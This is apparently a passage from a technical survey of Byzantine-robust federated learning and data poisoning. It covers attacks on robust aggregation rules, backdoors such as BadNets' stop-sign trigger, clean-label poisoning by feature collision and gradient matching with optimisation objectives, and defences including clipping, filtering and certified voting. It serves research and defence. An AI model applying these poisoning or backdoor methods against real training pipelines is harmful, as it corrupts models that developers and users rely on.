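| MultiKrum, m = 5 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.83 |

The honest average is 1.0, so the plain average now does better than Krum, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean.

The attack shifts every parameter by a modest number of standard deviations. Enough attackers can even control the median, provided a few honest workers happen to lie further out than they do. Baruch and colleagues calculate that 24 attackers among 50 workers need two such honest workers, which allows a shift of about 1.75 standard deviations. Krum is also vulnerable, because a vector shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter is at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from each honest vector, the same as the honest vectors are from each other, and its identical copies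 lower its score further. The attackers' shifts add up over time, whereas honest errors point in different directions and tend to cancel out.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers, who returned updated parameters instead of gradients. Their small CIFAR-10 network reached an accuracy of 59.6% without an attack. When a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These falls must be relative, since a fall of 66 percentage points would exceed the network's original accuracy, so accuracy with Krum ended up at about 20%. It was 20.9% when all the workers applied the same shift, and the similarity makes sense because Krum uses one worker's vector unchanged. Averaging reduces the shift to a fifth of its size. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean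 because its first stage can increase the proportion of corrupt workers. If 12 of the 51 workers are corrupt, all 12 may be among the 27 that it keeps.

The attackers didn't need to see the other workers' data. Since all the workers draw on the same source, the corrupted ones could estimate the average and spread of the gradients from their own data. Changes kept within that spread could also plant a backdoor. With 12 corrupted workers, a bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image produced the attackers' chosen label 81% of the time under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 52% and 56%. Plain averaging resisted this backdoor on CIFAR-10, but Baruch and colleagues don't recommend it, because a single attacker could still shift the average by sending an extreme value such as −19.

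A month later, *Fall of Empires* (2019) attacked the direction of the update. A small enough step lowers the loss if the update's inner product with the true gradient is positive, which means that the two point less than 90 degrees apart. Many proofs instead limited the distance between them, but when the true gradient is short, an update can be close to it and still point the wrong way. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 and five honest workers send −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If two attackers send −0.2, the median becomes −0.1 and Krum returns −0.2, so both rules move the parameter in the wrong direction. The average is 0.014, which still has the right sign. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Krum, which assumes that the honest errors are small compared with the gradient, an assumption that fails when training is nearly finished.

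### Reducing the honest spread

Both attacks stay within the variation among honest gradients, so an obvious defence is to reduce that variation before the server applies its rule.

With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, instead of the latest one. If the errors in different rounds are independent, the standard deviation of what honest workers send settles at σ·√((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. An attacker who has to stay within one standard deviation can then push less than a quarter as far for β = 0.9, and about a fourteenth as far for β = 0.99. The drawback is that a long running average includes gradients computed at parameters the model no longer has. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) is one of several works that use momentum this way. Gaucher, Dieuleveut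 and Hendrikx (2026) note in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that when honest gradients contain random errors, a server can reach the lowest possible error only if it can track which worker sent what from round to round.

Momentum does not help with lasting differences between the workers' data, known as heterogeneity. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly pensioners, their gradients will differ no matter how long each is averaged. Krum then does badly even without an attack, because it uses only one hospital's gradient.

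Bucketing deals with this by shuffling the n vectors, averaging them in small groups and applying the robust rule to the group averages. Groups of two roughly halve the variance, but one attacker contaminates a whole group. If four of 20 workers are attackers, they can contaminate up to four of the ten group averages, raising the share of bad inputs from 20% to 40%. With groups of three, the attackers could control a majority.

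Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids random grouping. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself. In the example with two attackers at −19, the five vectors nearest to any honest vector are the honest ones, so all five become 1.0. The attackers' vectors become −7.12. Krum, which chose 1.2 before, now returns 1.0, and so does the median. A subtler attacker's vectors will enter some of the averages, but every honest vector's average still includes at least n − 2f honest vectors. Allouah and colleagues proved that with this step Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

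### How close any rule can get

"Best possible" needs a measure. Allouah and colleagues call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²

where V̄ is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server can't tell which n − f vectors are honest. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the vectors in S. With κ = 4, the output can miss the honest average by at most two standard deviations.

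A rule that satisfies this for one κ also satisfies it for any larger one, so a proof of robustness may use a larger κ than necessary and make the rule look worse than it is. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works. A short example proves that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

Suppose the server receives n − f zeros and f ones. The honest workers may be the ones who sent the zeros. Their variance is then zero, so a rule with any finite κ must output exactly 0. But the honest workers may equally be the f who sent ones together with n − 2f of those who sent zeros. In that case the honest average is f/(n − f), and the output of 0 misses it by a squared distance of f²/(n − f)². The honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

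κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f)

The argument resembles Kearns and Li's argument about two worlds, in which identical data required different answers. It also shows why attackers must be in the minority, since the bound goes to infinity as f approaches n/2.

For 20 workers and four attackers, the floor is 4/12, or 0.33. Bareilles and colleagues proved new limits for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum, in the version that takes the m lowest scores, is robust at all. Gaucher and colleagues list upper limits for other rules. With the same 20 workers, these work out as follows:

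| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Geometric median | 0.33 | 7.11 |
| Huber-type rule | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Krum's upper limit is (√2 + 1)²·(n − f)/(n − 2f). The one for MultiKrum with m = n − f is

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²

(The main theorem of Bareilles and colleagues prints the inequality for this upper limit the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

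The lower limits come from examples, each with twenty workers, four of them attackers. For Krum, suppose nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0. Krum outputs 0. If the attackers are among those who sent 0, the honest average is 9/16, and the squared error is 1.29 times the honest variance. Krum misses even though no worker sent an unusual value, because it returns one of the submitted vectors and the honest average lies between the two groups. For MultiKrum, suppose four workers send −1, twelve send 0 and four send slightly less than 1. MultiKrum keeps the zeros and the near-ones, so it outputs about 0.25. If the attackers sent the near-ones, the honest average is −0.25.

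Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners prefer MultiKrum, and its upper limit is never worse than Krum's. But their ranges in the table overlap, so the table doesn't prove that MultiKrum is more robust. The Huber-type rule limits the influence of distant vectors and treats nearby ones much as an average would. It has the strongest guarantee here, within a factor of three of the floor. The exact coefficients of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median remain unknown.

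### What the convergence theorems promise

A robustness coefficient describes only one round of training. To determine where training ends up, Gaucher and colleagues treat the server's output as an inexact gradient, meaning the average of the honest gradients plus an error of limited size. Optimisation researchers had already studied gradient descent with such errors, so their theorems apply here.

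The size of the error depends on heterogeneity. Suppose that, at any parameter values, the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average is at most G² + B²·‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the honest average. G measures the disagreement that remains even at the best parameters for the honest workers as a group, and B measures the part that grows with the gradient. A rule with coefficient κ then gives a squared error of at most κG² + κB²·‖∇L‖². If the honest loss is smooth and curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, and κB² is below 1, then after K steps of size α

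excess loss ≤ (1 − αμ(1 − κB²))ᴷ · (initial excess loss) + κG² / (μ(1 − κB²))

Excess loss is the loss above the lowest value achievable on the honest data. The first term shrinks towards zero with more steps. The second term remains, so training may end near the honest optimum rather than at it. This remaining error grows with the heterogeneity G² and disappears if the honest workers agree perfectly at the optimum.

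No algorithm can remove this error in general. Gaucher and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for some honest losses, every algorithm has an excess loss of at least

(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

and that no useful guarantee is possible if the share of attackers exceeds 1/(2 + B²). With B² = 3 the limit is a fifth, so four attackers among 20 workers is already the most that any method can handle. The upper and lower bounds have the same form but not the same size. For 20 workers, four attackers and B = 0, the lower bound is 0.04·G²/μ. The guarantee with the Huber-type rule is G²/μ, 24 times as much.

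The inexact-gradient view also helps with speed. The number of rounds an accelerated method needs grows with the square root of the condition number, a measure of how much the loss's curvature varies across directions, instead of the condition number itself. Gaucher and colleagues proved that such a method can reach an error of the same order as ordinary gradient descent, but it tolerates a smaller share of attackers. In the worst case, ignoring constants, the tolerable share for a condition number of 100 drops from about one in 100 to one in 1,000.

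These results require a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which a neural network's loss does not. For networks, the theorems generally guarantee only that training reaches a nearly flat region, and the objection of El Mhamdi and colleagues still applies. The measure of spread also adds up the variance of every parameter, so a fixed κ can allow a large total error in a large model.

Researchers have also extended the theory to conditions closer to practice. A server that contacts only some of the workers in each round may by chance reach mostly attackers. If it picks five at random from 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, attackers are the majority in about 3% of rounds. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that training can tolerate this if the server clips the differences between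 successive gradients, which limits the damage from any one round. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, address differences between workers' data. Most rules give equal weight to every worker they keep, which can leave some kinds of data under-represented. Parsa and colleagues learn the weights along with the model, cap each one, and force some to zero. In an MNIST example with very uneven data and 40% malicious workers, the attackers' weights stayed close to zero. The method needs two exchanges with the workers per training step instead of one.

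### Attackers with less power

The theorems assume attackers who know everything and coordinate perfectly. In a federated system with a million phones, controlling a fifth of them would mean secretly running a network of 200,000 devices. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, studied an attack in which compromised devices never communicate with each other. Malware on each device starts from the honest update and pushes it backwards by an amount that should pass for normal variation. It estimates that amount from the models the server has sent out so far, without seeing other devices' updates or knowing which rule the server uses.

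With 50 participants, a fifth of them malicious, the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 percentage points under MultiKrum, 26 under the coordinate-wise median and 51 under the trimmed mean. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell from 87% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so the resilience of averaging that Baruch and colleagues saw was specific to their attack. Coordination didn't help the attackers against MultiKrum, where the attack of Baruch and colleagues also cut accuracy by 22 points.

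A defence called FLTrust held up best, losing nine points. Its server keeps a small trusted data set, computes a reference gradient from it and filters out updates that point in other directions. The lower bound f/(n − 2f) assumes the server has no such data. With trusted data, the server may be able to tell which of the two possible groups of workers is the honest one. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding any participant's data. A public or purchased data set might avoid the problem, but it would have to resemble the participants' data.

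*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies still weaker attackers, who follow the training procedure and can corrupt only the labels of their own data. There is no server, so each participant exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and combines the ones it receives. In one experiment, ten participants each held images of a single MNIST digit, and one had reversed its labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. Peng and colleagues compared a weighted average with five robust rules on two network layouts. The average performed well on both, but the robust rules did much worse than it on one layout.

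The average does well here because the experiment uses softmax regression, a simple classifier for which there is a fixed limit to how far wrong labels can move a participant's gradient from the honest average. Mislabelling therefore cannot produce the equivalent of −19. When the honest participants hold very different data, their own gradients differ from that average by about as much. A robust rule then gains little and risks discarding an honest participant who is the only source of some digit.

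Peng and colleagues proved that, with enough heterogeneity, the average can beat robust rules in several situations. One is when poisoned participants make up a larger share of some honest participant's neighbours than of the whole network. For example, if one participant in ten is poisoned, an honest one with two neighbours may have a poisoned neighbour, so one of the three models it combines is bad. Another situation is when honest participants are connected to each other only through poisoned ones. A robust rule that ignores the poisoned participants then splits the network in two, while an average still lets information through. The result depends on the attackers changing only labels. An attacker who can also alter the images has more control over the gradients, and Bouaziz and colleagues used that control to turn gradient attacks into poisoned data.

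## Poisoned examples that look harmless, from 2017

Someone may well look at a training image and notice something wrong, whereas nobody looks at the gradients that a worker sends to a server. The first backdoor attacks on image networks ignored the risk of inspection and used plainly wrong labels. Within three years, researchers could change a network's answer using photographs that looked normal and had the right labels.

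### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors by copying some of the training images, adding a small mark to each copy and changing its label. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the mark could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. For all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the network gave the chosen wrong answer on more than 99.9% of marked test images, and its error on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

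Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 images of American road signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified over 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on signs without one stayed within three points of a clean network's 90%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

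The backdoor partly survived retraining. When a user kept the network's early layers and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, accuracy was 75% without the trigger and 62% with it.

Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains networks for its customers, or someone who publishes a pretrained network for download. Such an attacker controls all of training, so no outsider checks the labels. Someone who can only contribute images is in a weaker position, because anyone who looked would notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit.

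### Colliding with the target

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed the need for false labels and for a trigger. Their attack exploits a form of transfer learning that many developers use to build image classifiers. All the layers of a network except the last convert an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in the space of features. A developer with few images can download a network that someone else trained on a large collection, freeze its feature layers and train only a new last layer.

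Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to call a particular fish t a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and looks for a poisoned image p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖p − b‖²

where f gives an image's features. The first term moves the features of p towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, so a person will label it "dog". When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary has to shift to put p on the dog side. The fish lies almost on top of p in feature space, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. The attacker has to know the feature layers but not the training data, which is plausible when so many developers download the same public networks.

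Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned image to 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points. But the setting favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could always fit the poisoned one.

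An attack with a single poisoned image failed when the victim trained every layer. In a small CIFAR-10 network, training hardly moved the final decision boundary. Instead, it changed the early layers until the poisoned image's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack depends on a flaw in the network that gives the poisoned image and the target similar features, and training on the correctly labelled poisoned image corrects that flaw.

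To make the collision harder to undo, Shafahi and colleagues overlaid a faint copy of the target on 50 different base images before optimising them. The network then classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials, but it had started from pretrained parameters and trained for only ten more epochs (passes through the data).

A collision in one network's feature space may also not exist in another's. The convex polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), therefore surrounds the target with several poisoned images. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of theirs, f(t) = Σ cⱼ f(pⱼ), with non-negative weights that add up to one. For any linear score with weights w and offset s,

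w·f(t) + s = Σ cⱼ · (w·f(pⱼ) + s)

If the score is positive for every poisoned image, it must also be positive for the target. The attacker no longer needs an exact collision, but the argument still depends on training leaving the features mostly unchanged.

### Matching the target's gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks whose layers were all trained from random starting values. In their example, the attacker wants the network to classify a photograph of an otter as a dog. The attacker can alter genuine pictures of dogs so that their gradients push the parameters in the same direction as the otter photograph would if it were labelled "dog". Adding the mislabelled otter photograph to the training data would be easier, but a human checker would spot the false label.

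Let L_adv(θ) be the network's loss on the otter with the label "dog", which the attacker wants to be low. The attacker adds a small change Δᵢ to each of P training images xᵢ that already have the label "dog". No pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than ε. Ideally, the poisoned images' average gradient would equal ∇L_adv at every stage of training. That is infeasible because gradients change length enormously as training proceeds, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. They choose the changes that minimise

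B(Δ, θ) = 1 − cos(∇L_adv(θ), Σ ∇L(θ; xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ))

where cos(a, g) = a·g / (‖a‖·‖g‖) is the cosine similarity of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data, holds its parameters fixed, and adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce B. Unlike feature collision, this takes account of the parameters in every layer.

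The victim then trains as usual. A step of size α along a batch gradient g changes the attacker's loss by about −α · ∇L_adv·g, so the loss falls whenever the inner product is positive. Suppose a network has two parameters and ∇L_adv is (3, 4). A batch contains 99 clean images, whose gradients mostly cancel and average (0.1, −0.1), and one poisoned image with gradient (6, 8). The clean images alone give an inner product of −0.1, so a step would raise the attacker's loss by 0.1α. With the poisoned image included, the batch average is (0.159, −0.019) and the inner product is 0.40, so the step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.4α, even though every image is correctly labelled.

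This estimate holds for small steps. If M limits how quickly ∇L_adv can change as the parameters move, the attacker's loss is certain to fall when

α · M < 2 · cos(∇L_adv, g) · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖g‖

(Geiping and colleagues print the ratio of lengths upside down, which can't be right, because a longer g makes overshooting more likely.) They also give conditions under which training ends at a point where the attacker's loss is flat, though not necessarily low. The hardest condition to meet is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, because the attacker aligned them at only one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues don't prove that this happens, but in the network they measured, the average cosine similarity stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data.

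Victims also crop and flip training images at random, a standard technique called data augmentation. This cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 33%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison, success rose to 91%.

With 500 poisoned images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) and ε = 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. Feature collision succeeded in 1%, and MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates a few steps of the victim's training, succeeded in 43%. Creating the poison for MetaPoison took as much computing as roughly 8,900 epochs of training, compared with about one epoch for gradient matching.

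That saving made it possible to attack ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Changing pixel values by at most 8 in 0.05% of the photographs changed ResNet-18's answer for the target in 80% of trials. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains networks that its customers can't inspect. They tested one target, with the limit on pixel changes raised to 32, and the attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs.

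### What a success rate measures

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, suspected that published success rates depended on convenient test conditions. They first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and the convex polytope attack in 88%. The other two attacks were backdoors whose poisoned images kept their correct labels. The clean-label backdoor, which adds a patch to images already distorted to make them hard to classify, succeeded in 86% of trials. The hidden-trigger backdoor, whose poisoned images lie close in feature space to images containing the trigger, succeeded in 69%.

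Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Flipping the target photograph from left to right reduced feature collision to 7%, which is a problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misread a real car from any angle. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell to 18% against ResNet-18. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly damaged, including an unrecognisable cat.

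Stating the poison budget as a percentage was also misleading. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, attack success rates changed with no consistent trend.

They then tested all the attacks under the same rules, with ε = 8 and 100 randomly chosen targets for each CIFAR-10 test. They added gradient matching and bullseye polytope, a version of convex polytope that puts the target near the centre of the poisoned images. The attacker could poison 25 of 2,500 images when the victim adapted a pretrained network, or 500 of 50,000 when the victim trained from scratch.

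| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adapting a network the attacker knows | Adapting an unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 10% | 3% |

A published rate therefore depends on the network, the training recipe and the choice of targets as well as the attack, and this applies to low rates as much as high ones. The 26% for gradient matching is an average over three network designs. Under the same rules, Geiping and colleagues reported 45% for ResNet-18 but only 8% for VGG11, which they raised to 35% by crafting the poison on several designs at once. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured 75% for ResNet-18, again with 500 poisoned images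 and ε = 8.

Success rates also vary widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes as each of the other nine classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them. The hardest aeroplanes to poison were those that clean networks classified correctly throughout training. Attacks on these succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the aeroplanes that clean networks most often got wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest images and protecting the easiest ones first. An attacker who can choose among several targets will pick an easy one, so the 94% figure matters more for many defenders. However, some of these easy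 targets barely need poisoning, such as one car in the study that clean networks classified correctly less than 3% of the time.

### Clipping the gradients

Gradient matching is hard for outlier filters to detect because the poisoned images' features are spread out much like those of clean images. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposed leaving the data unchanged and limiting how much any example can change the parameters. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. In one successful attack, the poisoned examples' gradients were about 7.5 times as long on average.

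For their tests of this idea, which they call gradient shaping, Hong and colleagues borrowed a training method from privacy research. It shortens any gradient gᵢ that is longer than a limit C and adds random noise, so that the update uses

(1/|B|) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

In the two-parameter example, a limit of 1 shortens the poisoned gradient from (6, 8) to (0.6, 0.8). If the honest gradients are all shorter than 1, clipping leaves them unchanged. The inner product with the attacker's gradient is then about −0.05, and the attack fails. But an attacker with three such images in the batch makes it positive again, at +0.05. Clipping limits each gradient's length without changing its direction, so several poisoned examples whose gradients point in similar directions can still outweigh the honest ones.

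Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. On a set of shopping records, clipping cut the success rate of a feature-collision attack with one poisoned example from 47% to 9%. With several poisoned examples, the attack still succeeded over 94% of the time, although the average number it needed rose from about one to five. Adding noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost three-quarters of its accuracy. The noise stays the same size throughout training while the gradients from clean examples shrink, so it eventually outweighs them. Geiping and colleagues found a similar trade-off with gradient matching on CIFAR-10, where reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

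Clipping also failed against Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 availability attack, and in one setting made the damage slightly worse. That attack used thousands of copies of a few images, including 3,970 of the same coat. Hong and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and a developer could delete the duplicates. Hong and colleagues present gradient shaping as a direction for research, since no setting they tried stopped every attack without an unacceptable trade-off. Researchers later used the same clipping and noise to prove certificates.

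### Attacks and filters in 2026

Human inspection is no longer much of a safeguard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators examined images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels.

Automatic filters do better, at least against attacks designed without them in mind. Han and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10. Deep k-NN discards an image if its label disagrees with most of its nearest neighbours in feature space. EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. Their own method, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has checked, by default two poisoned and 20 clean. It discards any image that resembles the poisoned ones more than the clean ones, giving the closest matches the most weight. Against gradient matching with 500 poisoned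 images and ε = 16, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Images discarded | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |

SAGE is by far the most precise, but the attack success rates should be read with some caution. Each comes from 20 trials, so 5% means one success. Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned images in place, yet the attack nearly stopped working. Discarding 225 of 50,000 images also shouldn't lower accuracy by five points. The training of the defended and undefended networks probably differed in some other way, which may explain part of the fall in attack success.

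Backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels have also improved. The Narcissus trigger is designed without access to the victim's training data, and Wicked Oddities selects the most useful images to poison. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, these attacks succeeded on 90–94% of test images that contained the trigger. The defence SAGE reduced this to between 13% and 46%. The filter FLARE reduced it to 10% or less, but the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 50%.

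An attacker who knows about SAGE could try to make poisoned images resemble the clean ones the expert has checked. Han and colleagues argue that this is difficult, partly because SAGE learns its features from a separate data set. SAGE also depends on someone finding the first two poisoned images, which the professional annotators would usually have missed.

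## Voting and randomised training as certified defences, from 2019

SAGE and the other filters help only if a person or a program can recognise a poisoned image. Voting defences limit how many models the poison can influence, without trying to recognise or remove it.

### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi published the simplest of these defences, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2020. The defender divides the training set into k parts that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. Each model then votes on the class of a photograph, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one listed first wins.

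A hash function, which is a fixed calculation that turns an example into a number, determines which part each example goes into. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder, so an image's part depends only on the image. If the defender instead assigned images to the parts in turn, one extra image near the start would move every later image to a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so that a model whose part hasn't changed comes out exactly the same. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each part before training and fixing the random seeds.

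Inserting or deleting one example then affects one part, one model and at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, 30 for cat, 14 for dog and 6 for frog. The attacker does the most damage by turning a cat vote into a dog vote, which narrows the gap of 16 by two. After eight changes the vote is 22 to 22. If cat comes before dog in the list, cat still wins, and the certificate is eight. If dog comes first, the eighth change is enough to flip the answer, and the certificate is seven. In general, if the winning class c has n_c votes, no attack can change the answer with ρ or fewer insertions and deletions, where

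ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and t_c′ is 1 if the tie rule favours c′ over c and 0 otherwise. A replacement counts as two changes, so a certificate of eight covers four replacements and a certificate of seven covers three.

The defender can calculate the certificate from the data that arrived, poisoned or not. If the certificate is eight and the attacker made at most eight changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which parts to poison and a single poisoned example gives complete control of a model. The proof makes no assumption about the loss, so the certificate applies to neural networks, unlike the 2017 certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues.

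### The price of small training sets

A vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, which seems to argue for as many models as possible. But more models means less training data for each. Levine and Feizi measured the effect:

| Data set | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
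| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a model trained on 20 of them gets half the test images right. The models' mistakes are scattered over the other classes, so a vote among 3,000 models reaches 93% accuracy, and half the test images stay correct after more than 500 insertions. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder, and splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 lowers both the accuracy and the typical certificate, because the extra votes don't make up for the narrower margins. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half the images even without an attack.

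How much a model can learn from its examples matters more than how many it has, as Levine and Feizi showed with a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models can safely share features learned from the whole collection without labels, so the defender has to divide only the labels among them. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels each, a single CIFAR-10 model then reached 76% accuracy instead of 23%, and the vote reached 89%. The vote stayed correct on half the test images against 392 changed labels. The improvement depends on unaltered images, so it offers no protection against the clean-label attacks of the previous section.

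A larger training set doesn't necessarily prevent the loss of accuracy that comes from dividing the data. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tried Deep Partition Aggregation on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. One network trained on everything classified 52.5% of test images correctly. Dividing the data into three parts lowered this to 35.9%, and 16 parts lowered it to 18.3%. With 16 parts, each network had about 80,000 photographs, or only about 80 for each of the 1,000 classes. Wang and Feizi also made the networks narrower as the parts became smaller, which kept total training time below that of the single network but may have reduced accuracy.

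Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many parts a task can support by dividing the size of the data set by the number of examples a model needs for acceptable accuracy. If 1,000 photographs are enough, a set of 50,000 supports about 50 parts. Doubling the data would raise this to about 100, as would a training method that needs half as many examples. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which they cite, implies that little besides such training methods could improve much on voting. The estimate is easy to make because the defender can train one model on a small share of the data before training the rest.

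In practice, voting can protect against more poison than it certifies. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by pasting a black square of 16 × 16 pixels onto 32 training images and giving them a false label. The attack succeeded on 70% of test images against a single network and on 23% against 16 voting models, which could not have certified more than eight changes. With 384 poisoned images, however, it succeeded on 97%, almost as often as without the defence. Voting worked better against a single-pixel trigger, cutting its success rate from 67% to 0.35% even with 1,281 poisoned images. Wang and Feizi attribute this to attacks that need a certain number of poisoned examples, not just a certain proportion, before a model learns the trigger. Dividing the data keeps the proportion the same but gives each model fewer poisoned examples.

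### Getting more out of the votes

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every change turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed Finite Aggregation, which instead counts the votes that each change could affect.

The defender splits the training set into k·d small parts and gives each part to d of k·d models. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 parts and 1,600 models. Each model receives 32 parts, so it still trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the votes fall in the same proportions as before, cat gets 960, dog 448 and frog 192. One poisoned image can affect 32 models. If all 32 switched from cat to dog, the gap of 512 would shrink by 64, so the certificate would again be eight.

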